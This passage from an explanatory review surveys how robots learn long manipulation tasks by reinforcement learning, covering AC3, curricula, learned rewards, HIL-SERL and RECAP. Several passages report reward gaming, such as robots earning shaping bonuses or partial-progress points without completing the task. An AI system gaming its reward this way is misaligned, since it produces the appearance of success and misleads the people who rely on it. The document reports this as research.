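*Actor-Critic for Continuous Action Chunks* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called AC3 that tries to control this. AC3 has a policy, the "actor", and a value function, the "critic". The critic learns from all attempts, using multi-step returns that fit inside one action chunk. The actor learns only from demonstrations and successful attempts, because the critic's estimates are least reliable elsewhere. The actor performed worse when Yang and colleagues also trained it on failures.

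AC3 also adds a small reward of 0.1 at regular intervals in an episode if the current situation resembles one from a demonstration. A success earns 1, so a robot could earn as much by staying near familiar situations and collecting ten of these bonuses without finishing the task. Training the actor only on successful episodes should limit this risk.

AC3 achieved higher success rates than competing methods on most of 25 simulated tasks, using camera images of 84 by 84 pixels. It had 10 demonstrations for each of the 15 two-armed household tasks and 100 for each of the 10 tabletop tasks. These results come from both imitation and trial and error, and the method assumes that the robot can sometimes succeed.

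### Practising easier versions first

A reward for each stage would greatly shorten the 190-year wait. If the robot had a one-in-ten chance of completing each stage and never forgot a stage after its first success, it would need about 80 attempts instead of 100 million. In practice, the chance of completing a single stage can be much lower than one in ten, so Heravi and colleagues combined subgoals with a curriculum, a sequence of practice tasks that starts easy and gets harder.

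The researchers had a language model divide each task into subtasks and list what could be changed to make each one easier, such as how far a drawer has to open. An algorithm then adjusted the difficulty as the robot improved. The robot received a reward only when it completed a subtask. For the comparison in the last column, the researchers instead used rewards for partial progress, which they tuned by hand.

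| Task | Final reward only | Subgoals only | Subgoals and curriculum | Subgoals and partial-progress rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 0% | 0% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Put a bowl on a plate | 0% | 11.8% | 90.7% | 71.0% |
| Put ketchup in a basket | 0% | 0% | 89.4% | 29.8% |
| Turn on a stove and put a pot on it | 0% | 8.2% | 60.6% | 21.1% |
| Put a mug in a microwave and close it | 0% | 0% | 75.9% | 0% |

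For the bowl task with subgoals only, the paper's text gives 32.8% instead of 11.8%, but both figures are far below the result with a curriculum. The partial-progress rewards did poorly on the longer tasks partly because they encouraged sloppy movements that earned points without meeting every condition for success. A curriculum designed by people did better than the language model's on three of the five tasks.

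These experiments ran in simulation and used object positions instead of images. The method also needs a ready-made vocabulary for describing the scene and a way to set up each practice task at the chosen difficulty. A simulator can place a gripper next to a drawer handle instantly, but with a real robot, someone has to arrange the scene.

Engineers can also make practice easier in simulation by changing the physics. *Learning Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation Skills via Privileged Action* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) loosened physical constraints and added virtual forces as part of a curriculum to help the robot interact with objects. The robot learned to push an object out of a position where it couldn't be grasped and then lift it, in cases where competing methods failed. A real robot doesn't have these virtual forces, so the final policy has to work without them.

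### Dividing control between two levels

Subgoals can also simplify the policy itself. If a high-level policy picks subgoals for a low-level one, neither has to connect the first movement directly to the final outcome. Park and colleagues combined this structure with multi-step returns, and the resulting method was the only one in their study that made real progress on all four tasks.

A good subgoal has to be useful and within reach. In *Dream What I Can*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) chose subgoal images from videos of robots by scoring both qualities. Their reachability score is the expected value of $\gamma^\tau$, where $\tau$ is the number of steps needed to reach an image and $\gamma$ is 0.95. An image 10 steps away scores 0.60 and one 100 steps away scores 0.006. The discounting that makes a distant reward hard to learn from is helpful here because it favors subgoals the robot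 can reach soon. A video-generation model then learned to produce similar subgoals for new scenes.

This system succeeded in 91.2% of attempts on LIBERO-Long, a simulated set of multi-step tasks, with a low-level policy of only 0.1 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues also used it on a physical two-armed robot that folded boxes and packed objects. The low-level policy imitated recorded actions instead of learning by trial and error, and the system used reinforcement learning only to estimate reachability from existing videos. The approach assumes that the controller can do roughly what the robots in the videos did.

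### Giving rewards along the way

Denser rewards mainly help with credit assignment, because the robot finds out sooner whether an action helped. Such rewards are difficult to write by hand, so several teams learn them from demonstrations, videos or general-purpose models. *Multi-Stage Manipulation with Demonstration-Augmented Reward, Policy, and World Model Learning* presents DEMO³, which learns a reward for each stage of a task from as few as five demonstrations. It also trains a world model, which predicts what the robot will observe after an action. Across 16 simulated tasks, DEMO³ improved data efficiency over earlier methods by 40% on average, and by 70% on especially difficult tasks. It assumes that the task divides into recognisable stages.

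A vision-language model can estimate progress without training on the task by comparing camera images with a written description. If the only description is of the finished job, the score barely changes during the early stages, so a separate description for each stage works better.

The estimates can also be badly wrong. *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (Yong, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of five successive progress estimates: 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2. If the robot earns a reward whenever progress reaches a new high, the false peak gives it an unearned reward of 0.8, and real progress then earns nothing until it passes 0.9. The team removed such peaks by comparing each estimate with its neighbours, and used the estimates only to get the value function started, for 200,000 of 50 million training steps.

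In simulated navigation and object-fetching tasks, their method raised the success rate by up to 56 percentage points over the original imitation-trained policy. Most of that gain came from reinforcement learning in general, since the method beat earlier reinforcement learning methods by at most 5 points on familiar tasks and 10 on unfamiliar ones. Learned rewards can give high scores to outright failures, which becomes a safety problem when a robot optimises those rewards.

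The clearest result on a physical robot comes from an eight-stage task in which the robot has 120 seconds to pull one towel from a pile, flatten it, fold it four times and put it in a box. In *ARM*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked people to label short stretches of video as progress, regress or no change. This was two and a half times as fast as marking the exact boundaries of each stage. A model learned to predict these labels, and the team added up its predictions to estimate progress throughout each recording.

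The policy then learned to imitate 972 recorded episodes, including 163 in which the robot's errors were corrected. Training gave more weight to actions that led to more progress. An action chunk with average progress got a weight of one half, and one at least two standard deviations below average got zero.

| Training method | Success | Towels folded per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 62.1% | 18 |
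| Imitation weighted by an earlier reward model | 78.5% | 24 |
| Imitation weighted by ARM | 99.4% | 32 |

Some of the gain came from a better way of calculating the weights, since ARM's labels with the earlier weighting method gave 92.3%. The approach assumes that people can tell from video whether the robot is making progress, and that the recordings already contain enough good actions to copy. Plain imitation's 62.1% success rate corresponds to about 94% reliability at each of the eight stages, if the stages are equally hard and independent. The demonstrations had therefore already solved most of the exploration problem. ARM helped by picking out the better actions in those recordings, and the robot did no trial-and-error practice.

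## Why is handling objects harder to learn than walking?

Engineers have trained walking robots in simulation for years. In 2020, Joonho Lee and colleagues trained a controller for a four-legged robot entirely in simulation. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) cites this work as an example. The controller had no camera and sensed only the joints and the body's balance, yet the real robot crossed mud, snow and rubble, none of which had been in its training. Manipulation, the field's word for handling objects, is only now following. Docca describes a shift from walking to tasks such as aligning gears and connecting cables at the Conference on Robot Learning in November 2026.

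A walking robot deals mostly with the ground and its own body, whose weight and joint limits its engineers know. Small errors rarely matter, because a foot that lands two centimetres off target usually still holds and the next step corrects the error. The robot can also use joint sensors, whose readings don't change with the lighting. A robot that handles objects has to deal with a different shape, weight and surface each time, and it often has to place the object to within a millimetre.

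### Contact

Feet strike the ground too, so contact alone doesn't explain the difference. The trouble comes from contact combined with tight tolerances. Take a metal pin that has to go into a hole 0.1 mm wider than the pin. Once the pin is 20 mm deep, the angle at which it can tilt before it touches both sides of the hole is roughly the clearance $c$ divided by the depth $L$:

$$\theta \approx \frac{c}{L} = \frac{0.1}{20} = 0.005 \text{ radians} \approx 0.3°$$

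Beyond that angle, friction at the two points of contact resists the push. Pushing harder also presses the surfaces together harder, so the pin can jam.

A camera may not reveal such a small error. If an image 448 pixels wide covers half a metre of table, each pixel covers about 1.1 mm, or eleven times the clearance. With a wrist camera that sees only 10 cm of the scene, each pixel covers about 0.2 mm, which is still too coarse.

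Forces also change abruptly at the moment of touch. In free air, an arm 2 mm away from its ideal path meets no resistance. If the pin has hit the rim of the hole, the arm pushes with a force that grows with the distance between its actual position $x$ and its target:

$$F = K(x_{\text{target}} - x)$$

Here $K$ is the stiffness of the low-level controller. At 10,000 newtons per metre, an error of 2 mm produces 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-kilogram bag. At ten times that stiffness, the same error produces 200 newtons, enough to bend a connector.

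Handling objects is harder to learn partly because two nearly identical commands can have opposite results. When a robot inserts a pin into a hole, for example, one command may seat the pin while the other jams it. Neural networks tend to learn smooth relationships, so a value function may blur the boundary between the two. The policy may also react too late. If it makes a decision every 0.3 seconds and the arm moves at 2 cm a second, the pin travels 6 mm between decisions.

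Engineers can reduce the forces by making the arm behave like a soft spring. Luo and colleagues did this with an impedance controller, which sets how strongly the arm resists being pushed away from its target, and limited how far the target could be from the arm's current position. With a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre and a limit of 5 mm, for example, the spring force can't exceed 10 newtons. But a softer arm is less precise and may not push hard enough to seat a tight plug.

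Engineers also have older methods for insertion, such as a flexible wrist or a programmed search around the hole. Luo and colleagues object that many of these don't use vision or need separate development for every task. One of their tasks was fitting a timing belt, a toothed loop that runs around pulleys. One arm has to adjust the tensioner while the other guides the belt, and each has to react to what the other does. Their robots learned from demonstrations, human corrections and trial and error. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training, they succeeded nearly every time on almost all the tasks they tried. Robots can therefore learn to handle contact when they practise one short task in one place. It is harder when they have to handle unfamiliar parts or make many precise contacts in a row.

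### Cloth, cables and liquids

Six numbers describe a rigid object's position and orientation, three for each. Cloth has no such short description. Representing a shirt as a grid of 50 by 50 points takes 7,500 numbers for the positions alone, and still leaves out how the fabric stretches and where it sticks to itself. Cables need fewer numbers, but they twist, and pulling one end can tighten a loop somewhere else. Liquids split and merge, so the number of separate things to track can change.

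The robot also can't see much of this state. A crumpled shirt may have a sleeve folded inside it, and two heaps that look the same can unfold differently when the robot lifts a corner. Simulators have begun to model cables and cloth, but someone writing a controller by hand would still have to decide which of the thousands of numbers matter. Learning directly from images avoids that decision, because the policy only has to learn features that help it choose its next movement.

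But a complicated state doesn't always make a task hard. Robots now fold laundry more reliably than they screw in light bulbs, even though a bulb is rigid, partly because folding tolerates errors. A towel whose edges miss each other by a centimetre still counts as folded, and the robot can smooth it again. Gravity also helps, since cloth held by two corners hangs almost flat. Thin plastic is harder to handle when a robot has to knot it or press a narrow seal together, as Google DeepMind's tests with bags show.

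### Hands

A typical two-fingered gripper has one movement, opening and closing. According to Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, the five-fingered SharpaWave hand that Google DeepMind fits to the Apollo 2 humanoid has 22 degrees of freedom, or independent movements. If each could take only three positions, the hand would have $3^{22}$ possible postures, about 31 billion, while the gripper would have three. Few of those postures are useful for any one job, so random exploration wastes far more time with a hand.

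Fingers also touch an object in several places at once, and most robots can sense little of this contact. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), a smaller model that runs on the robot itself, takes in text, images and the robot's sense of its own position. Its developers list robots with many degrees of freedom among its known limitations. Figure puts touch sensors in its robot's fingertips, but touch data remain scarce. A person who demonstrates a task by remote control often can't feel the object either, so they have to judge the grip by eye.

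The main Gemini Robotics 2 model, released in July 2026, did much better with grippers than with five-fingered hands on most tasks. The success rates below come from Google DeepMind's own charts, as reported in humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

| Robot and hand | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
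| | Tie a trash bag | 44% |
| | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Two Franka arms, two-fingered gripper | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| | Sort varied tools into a kit | 78.9% |
| | Pick up and place objects | 74.2% |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands, whole body | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |

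The two light-bulb tasks use the same robot, hand and model, so the gap between 92% and 36% must come from the tasks. When the robot unscrews a bulb, the thread already holds the bulb straight. The fingers only have to turn it the right way, and can try again if they slip. To screw a bulb in, the robot has to line it up with a socket that its fingers partly hide, find the start of the thread and turn the bulb without tilting it. It must let go and grip again several times while the bulb is barely held, and stop when the bulb is tight.

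All five SharpaWave figures are multiples of 4%, which is consistent with 25 attempts at each task. If so, the 95% confidence intervals are about 75% to 98% for unscrewing and 20% to 55% for screwing in. These don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The comparison between hands and grippers is weaker evidence because the two groups did different tasks. Still, Google DeepMind concluded that "multi-finger dexterous manipulation remains challenging".

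These rates don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind trained the model for its demonstrations with a mix of human remote control, video examples and simulation, according to Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot*.

In another test, Google DeepMind's planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, gave instructions either to a learned policy or to a person operating a robot by remote control. The company reported a score of 60% with the policy and 74% with the person. The planner was the same in both cases, so some of the policy's failures probably came from how it moved the robot. People can also make sense of a vague instruction, which would account for part of the gap.

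Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, said in July that true dexterity was still a distant goal, according to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. Rao added that people adjust after one or two mistakes, while robots learn much less efficiently. By November the company was claiming "human-level dexterity" for the next version in its *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. That version's success rates on more than 200 real tasks were 30% to 100% higher than an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). If gains of that size applied to screwing in a bulb, the 36% would rise to between 47% and 72%. That would be a large improvement in under four months, but most people manage the task nearly every time.

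The new version also picked metal brackets out of bins and put them in order on Mercedes-Benz production lines, with a 96% success rate. 凤凰网 notes that the company didn't disclose how many attempts the robot made or how long the task took. Brackets are rigid, and dropping them into a container takes much less finger control than screwing in a bulb.

### Seeing and remembering

A robot's view of an object is often worst while it is handling the object, when a clear view matters most. As its fingers close around a plug, they cover the pins, and the arm may also block the overhead camera. A wrist camera gives a closer view, but its whole image changes whenever the arm moves.

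Small changes in the surroundings can matter too. If someone knocks a camera and turns it by one degree, an object 60 cm away appears to shift by about a centimetre. A policy that learned with the camera in its old position may reach for the wrong place. Sunlight moving across a steel coffee machine changes the reflections, even though nothing on the counter has moved. Engineers can train with varied lighting and camera positions, but this gives the policy more to learn.

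The robot also has to recognise when it has finished. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* calls this one of the hardest problems in robotics and gives tightening a light bulb as an example. A bulb one turn short of tight looks almost the same as one fully in. On Google DeepMind's tests, ER 2 judged success correctly from video 82.4% of the time. When asked which fifth of a task a moment belonged to, it was correct 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

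Memory helps when the current image doesn't show everything the robot needs to know. The simplest approach is to give the policy its earlier images as well, but three cameras that each save one image a second produce 2,700 images in 15 minutes. Processing them all for every decision would take longer and longer, so the robot would act on increasingly outdated information.

MEM, the system by Torne and colleagues, avoids this by keeping less than a minute of recent images and a written summary of anything older. The images can show where a cup was before the arm blocked it from view. The summary might record that the bread is in the pan and the butter is back in the fridge, which takes a dozen words instead of hundreds of images. The summary leaves out exact positions, but the robot can usually look for those again.

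Physical Intelligence says this combination makes complex tasks of more than ten minutes possible, longer than the company allowed for box assembly. A written memory can also preserve a mistake. If the robot records that it has tamped the coffee when it hasn't, later images of the locked portafilter won't reveal the error.

Longer image histories can cause a different error in imitation learning. People move smoothly, so a policy that sees its own recent movement can predict the demonstrator's next action fairly well by continuing in the same direction. When it controls a robot, such a policy may keep moving when it should react to something new.

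NVIDIA's RoboTTT was a finalist for the best-paper award at the November conference. According to Docca, it gives a policy about a thousand times more visual and movement history than the best existing policies have, without slowing each decision. "TTT" usually stands for test-time training, in which part of a network keeps learning while the system runs. The network stores the past in a fixed number of adjustable weights instead of a growing set of images, which would explain why the delay stays the same. At one observation per second, a thousand observations would cover almost 17 minutes, longer than most of the tasks described so far. How much the longer history improves a robot's success rate depends on whether the task needs it, and folding a towel that lies in plain view mostly doesn't.

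### Putting the scene back

After each practice attempt, somebody has to restore the starting conditions. For the espresso task, that means emptying and cleaning the portafilter, putting it back, replacing the cup and wiping up any spills. A simulated walking robot that falls over can start again at once.

Distinguishing two grips whose success rates differ by two percentage points takes about 10,000 attempts, as calculated earlier. If a person took one minute to reset the task after each attempt, the resets alone would take 167 hours. Some tasks also use up materials. Cardboard keeps its creases, so every attempt at assembling a box needs a fresh sheet.

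Hardware wears out during practice. Rubber fingertips lose their grip and gears develop play, so the robot changes slightly over a long training run. A policy that learned with new fingertips may squeeze too lightly once they are smooth. A hand with 22 small joints also has more parts that can break than a gripper does.

Reset-free learning reduces the need for human help by having the robot learn to do the reset itself. In its basic form, the robot alternates between two policies. The first attempts the task, and the second then earns its own reward for returning the objects to their starting positions. Both improve with practice.

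Luo and colleagues cite several versions of the idea. Abhishek Gupta and colleagues (2021) had a robot learn several tasks together, chosen so that one could begin where another had ended. Screwing in and unscrewing a light bulb would suit this approach, because each task leaves the bulb ready for the other. Henry Zhu and colleagues (2020) used a second policy that moved objects into new arrangements instead of restoring the old one. The robot then doesn't need an exact reset, and it gets more varied practice.

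Robots using these methods still need some help from people. If a bulb rolls off the table, for example, the robot can't reach it and will keep practising on an empty socket until someone helps. If the robot gets stuck in 2% of its cycles, it will run for about 50 cycles on average before it needs someone. At four minutes a cycle, that is a little over three hours, so one person could look after several robots. However, the robot may spend half its time practising resets, and the method doesn't work for steps that can't be reversed, such as grinding coffee beans.

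### How errors multiply over a long task

Contact, poor visibility and clumsy fingers each make a single stage less reliable, and the losses multiply over a long task, as they did for the robot putting away toys. If the stages are independent and the robot can't recover from a failure, its chance of finishing all $n$ stages is the product of its chances $p_i$ of completing each one:

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

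| Reliability of each stage | 5 stages | 10 stages | 20 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |

In a ten-stage task, a robot that is 99% reliable at each stage finishes about 90% of the time, and one that is 95% reliable finishes about 60% of the time. To finish 99% of its attempts, a robot would need to be about 99.9% reliable at every stage.

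The stages of a real task often affect one another. A robot that sets a portafilter down slightly crooked may count that stage as complete and then begin the next from a position it never encountered in training. If each stage were tested separately from a neat starting point, the success rates would then overstate how well the robot does on the whole task.

A walking robot stays upright because it recovers from nearly every bad step. It takes roughly 1,000 steps in ten minutes, and at 99% reliability per step, it would almost never complete them all without a bad one. Robots that handle objects can gain a lot from recovery too. Suppose a robot is 95% reliable at each of ten stages, notices four out of five of its failures and retries once, with the same chance of success. Each stage then succeeds 98.8% of the time, and the whole task succeeds 89% of the time instead of 60%. The robot can't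 retry after some failures, such as spilling the coffee or creasing the cardboard in the wrong place, so it has to get those stages right the first time.

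## How do robots learn such tasks by practising in the real world?

In 2018 Dmitry Kalashnikov and colleagues at Google showed with QT-Opt that robot arms could learn to grasp from camera images through large-scale practice. The arms made hundreds of thousands of attempts to pick objects out of bins, and a value network learned from all of them by Q-learning. Grasping suits this approach because an attempt takes seconds, the robot can check whether its gripper is holding something, and dropping the object back into the bin restores the scene. Making coffee has none of these advantages, so for harder tasks like this, researchers have relied on people to demonstrate the task, correct the robot and judge the outcome.

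### Learning a short task in an afternoon

Luo and colleagues designed HIL-SERL (human-in-the-loop sample-efficient robotic reinforcement learning) to learn one short task from very little practice. An operator first steers the robot to collect about 200 images of the finished task and 1,000 of anything else, which takes roughly five minutes. The team uses these images to train a classifier, a network that predicts from the camera view whether the task is complete. The robot gets a positive reward when the classifier detects success and zero otherwise. The classifiers were generally over 95% accurate, and the team added examples that the classifiers got wrong.

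The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot starts to practise. The learning algorithm is off-policy, so it can learn from actions the current policy didn't choose, such as a person's. It stores the demonstrations separately from the robot's own experience and takes half of every training batch from each, so that it keeps learning from successful behaviour throughout. Thirty ten-second demonstrations last only five minutes, so once the robot had an hour of its own experience, sampling at random from all the data would pick a demonstration only about 8% of the time.

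A value network learns $Q(o_t, a_t)$ by moving its estimate towards this target:

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma\, Q(o_{t+1}, a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_{t+1})$$

This is the one-step target of Q-learning, except that $a'$ is drawn from the current policy instead of being the action with the highest estimated value. The policy then shifts towards actions with high values, with a bonus for staying somewhat random so that it keeps exploring. Because $\gamma$ is below 1, an early success is worth more than a late one.

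While the robot practises, the operator watches and can take over with a 3D mouse. Corrections go into both stores, while the robot's own actions go only into the experience store. The operator steps in often at first and less as the robot improves, until it needs no help. A conventional controller limits the contact forces during practice.

The team compared the results with an imitation method that had the same number of practice episodes and a similar number of corrections. A person can't easily correct fast movements like those in the Jenga and pan-flipping tasks, so the imitation method instead learned from 50 demonstrations for Jenga and 200 for pan-flipping. A selection of the tasks shows how much the gains varied.

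| Task | Training time | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Seconds per attempt, imitation | Seconds per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Press a cable into a clip | 1.25 h | 95% | 100% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Fit a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
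| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 h | 8% | 100% | – | – |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 h | 46% | 100% | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Average over all tasks | – | 49.7% | 100% | 9.6 | 5.4 |

Luo and colleagues report an average relative gain of 101%, meaning that the success rate roughly doubled, from 49.7% to 100%. The robots also worked 1.8 times as fast. Most results come from 100 trials per task, and a robot that succeeds in all 100 could still have a true failure rate of about 3%.

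The robots also learned to recover from mistakes. When the dashboard panel jammed, the two arms lifted it away and approached again. When someone forced a gripper open mid-task, the robot picked the part up again. Luo and colleagues attribute this to practice, during which the robot ended up in many awkward positions and learned which movements got it out of them.

However, even the longest attempts in the study, at passing an object from one arm to the other, averaged only 13.6 seconds. To assemble a whole IKEA shelf, the team trained a separate policy for each of three stages and joined them with scripted movements. The robot completed the shelf in all ten trials, with up to two tries per stage, while the imitation version did so in only one. The researchers are uncertain whether the method would work for much longer tasks, and they didn't test it in unstructured surroundings.

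### What a correction teaches

Corrections help because a robot that copies people eventually makes a small mistake, such as placing its gripper slightly wrong. It then faces a situation that its demonstrations didn't cover, where it is likely to make a bigger mistake. A person who takes over at that point supplies training data for such situations.

Luo and colleagues tested how much human demonstrations and corrections helped on three of their tasks. Without either, the robot never succeeded at any of them. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it flipped the object every time, inserted the memory card 48% of the time and never fitted the dashboard panel. Corrections therefore mattered most where the robot had to keep reacting to contact.

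Badly timed help can disrupt learning. If the operator repeatedly takes over for a long stretch and finishes the task, the value network learns that the situations before the takeover lead to success. The policy couldn't have succeeded from there alone, so the value estimates are too high and training can become unstable. Luo and colleagues recommend making short, specific corrections and letting the robot explore the rest of the time.

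Some mistakes are also hard for a person to correct. A movement that takes half a second too long is harder to notice than a dropped cup. Amin and colleagues found that useful corrections became hard to give once their robot folded T-shirts almost as fast as the person collecting the data, so they used the robot's unassisted attempts for that task instead.

### Improving a long task in rounds

RECAP is the method behind π\*0.6, the model that runs the espresso robot. HIL-SERL trains a small network for a task lasting seconds, whereas RECAP improves a VLA with billions of parameters on tasks lasting minutes. In each round of practice, the robots collect several hundred attempts, the team retrains the networks, and the robots start the next round with the new policy.

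Before any practice, Amin and colleagues train a value function and a policy on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. They then adapt the policy to the chosen task by imitation, so that it succeeds often enough to learn from its own attempts. During practice, the robot makes some attempts alone and others with an operator who can intervene. Written as a formula, the espresso robot's reward is

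$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the attempt succeeded} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the attempt failed} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $C_{\text{fail}}$ is the penalty for failure. The reward counts only time and the final outcome, so a robot that bumps the grinder on its way to a good espresso loses nothing for the bump.

The team next trains the value function. To make different tasks comparable, they divide its values by the longest episode length for each task, so that they run from −1 to 0. The network doesn't output a single number. It assigns a probability to each of 201 bins across that range, and training minimises

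$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\sum_{t} H\big(R^B_t,\; p_\phi(V \mid o_t)\big)\right]$$

$R^B_t$ is the bin containing the actual reward still to come at step $t$, $p_\phi$ is the network's distribution over bins, and $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the correct bin a high probability. The value estimate is the average of the bins, weighted by their probabilities. Predicting a distribution lets the network represent an attempt that will probably finish in 30 seconds but may fail.

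This is a Monte Carlo method, so its estimates reflect how well people and earlier policies performed. Amin and colleagues accept this limitation because they found the method simple and very reliable.

### Labelling an action

An action gets the label "Advantage: positive" if its advantage, measured over 50 steps, is above a threshold $\epsilon$, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The policy receives the label as text, alongside its instruction.

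Suppose that the espresso robot is about to grip the portafilter. If the longest episode lasts 10,000 steps and the bins are evenly spaced, each is 50 steps, or one second, from the next. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Before the grip, the value function estimates that 4,000 steps remain.
2. One second later, it gives a probability of 60% to 3,950 steps and 40% to 3,900, which averages 3,930.
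3. The robot has lost 50 points in that second, so the advantage is −50 − 3,930 + 4,000 = +20.
4. With a threshold of +5, the action gets a positive label.
5. If the grip had been crooked and the estimate had risen to 4,300, the advantage would have been −350 and the label negative.

The team usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from practice got a positive label. For T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was already reliable but slow, they lowered this share to about 10%, so even an ordinary action could get a negative label. Corrections by a person always got a positive label, because the team assumed that experts correct well.

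The policy then trains on everything, including the failures:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t) \;-\; \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I_t, o_t)\big]$$

Both terms train the model to imitate, one without the label $I_t$ and one with it, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the labelled term. In practice, the team gets the same effect by leaving out the label 30% of the time. The action expert doesn't give exact probabilities for its movements, so the team replaces them in the formula with a measure of how well it turns noise into the recorded movement.

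When the robot works, its input always includes "Advantage: positive". An example shows why this improves the policy. Suppose the robot grips the portafilter high in 30 of 100 attempts and low in 70, and that 80% of the high grips but only 20% of the low ones get a positive label. That gives 24 high grips and 14 low ones with positive labels. A policy that reproduces the positively labelled actions will therefore grip high 63% of the time (24 out of 38). The share of high grips has more than doubled without a new demonstration.

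While operating, the robot can also exaggerate the difference between labelled and unlabelled behaviour. Amin and colleagues use this sparingly because strong settings can make the robot's movements too aggressive.

Other ways of using the advantages did worse. On T-shirts and shorts, the team used the same data with PPO and with advantage-weighted regression, which gives more weight to copying good actions and largely ignores bad ones. Neither did much better than the policy from before practice. PPO was stable only when each update was very small, and advantage-weighted regression made the robot slow.

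After each round, Amin and colleagues retrain both networks from their general pre-trained versions, having found that continuing from the previous round leads to gradual drift. They report that a round takes an average of about 200 hours of computing on one NVIDIA H100 chip, with a range of 20 to 520.

### What RECAP achieved

The main comparison is with the same model after it had learned the task from demonstrations but before it practised. Throughput is the number of successful attempts per hour, so it reflects both speed and reliability.

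| Task | Time limit | Practice attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 600 alone | Over 90% success; throughput up 50% |
| Fold varied laundry, scored on button-up shirts | 500 s | 450 alone, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; success below 90% |
| Make a double espresso | 200 s | 414 alone, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; over 90% success |
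| Assemble, label and stack boxes | 600 s | 1,200 alone, 720 with corrections | Throughput doubled in the second round; about 90% success at folding and at labelling |
| Fold one T-shirt with the collar up | 200 s | About 1,000 alone, 658 with corrections | 97% success |

The failure rate fell by about half on varied laundry and espresso. Box assembly improved less smoothly, with throughput dropping after the first round before rising in the second. Most of the remaining failures came from running out of time.

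These gains come from both trial and error and imitation, because many of the new recordings include human corrections. The T-shirts and shorts task is the clearest evidence for practice alone, since its two rounds used no corrections. For the collar task, the researchers write that the robot learned without interventions, but the appendix to their November 2025 version lists 658 correction episodes. In a T-shirts and shorts test added to the July 2026 conference version, a policy trained on demonstrations and corrections, but not on the robot's unassisted attempts, did worse than the full method. Amin and colleagues say that the more useful kind of data varies by task and that using both generally works best.

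The team also ran the robots for long periods. According to the conference paper, the espresso robot worked continuously for 13 hours, while the company says it made drinks from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m. Amin and colleagues had another robot fold 50 unfamiliar garments in a home new to it, and another assemble 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. Such runs can reveal problems that short tests miss, such as flattened boxes that stick together, but they reveal less about rare failures. Even if all 59 boxes were perfect, the true failure rate could be as high as 5%.

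### Practising only the hardest seconds

In many tasks, a general policy does most of the task well but fails at one delicate step. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) has the robot practise only that step. The method leaves the VLA unchanged during practice and trains two small networks alongside it, a policy and a value function.

The VLA's internal description of a scene is too large for small networks to learn from quickly. The team therefore trains an extra network to compress it into one short list of numbers, the RL token, from which another network must be able to reconstruct the original. The small policy receives this token, the robot's joint or gripper positions and the action chunk that the VLA proposes. It then edits the chunk. Training minimises

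$$-Q(x, a) + \beta \lVert a - \tilde{a} \rVert^2$$

where $x$ is the token together with the position readings, $a$ is the edited chunk, $\tilde{a}$ is the VLA's proposal and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from it. The robot therefore explores near movements that already make sense. To stop the small policy from just copying, the team hides the proposal from it in some of the training examples.

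Each chunk holds 10 commands and lasts a fifth of a second. The delicate part of a task lasts 5 to 20 seconds, so it takes 25 to 100 decisions instead of 250 to 1,000. A person chooses when to hand control to the small policy and judges the outcome. For use without a person, the team can train the VLA to predict when to hand over control.

In Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), practice raised a robot's success rate from 20% to 65% on the hardest of four tasks, driving a small screw with an electric screwdriver. The robot could already plug in a network cable reliably, but practice cut its median time from about 4.6 seconds (228 steps at 50 steps a second) to about 1.3 seconds (66 steps). A person steering the robot took a median of about 2.9 seconds (146 steps).

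Before practice, the robot often approached the port, backed away and tried again. Afterwards, it pushed the plug in with one smooth movement, and if the plug caught, it kept pressing and wiggled the plug. Xu and colleagues found no such wiggling in the demonstrations, which is good evidence that the robot learned it through practice.

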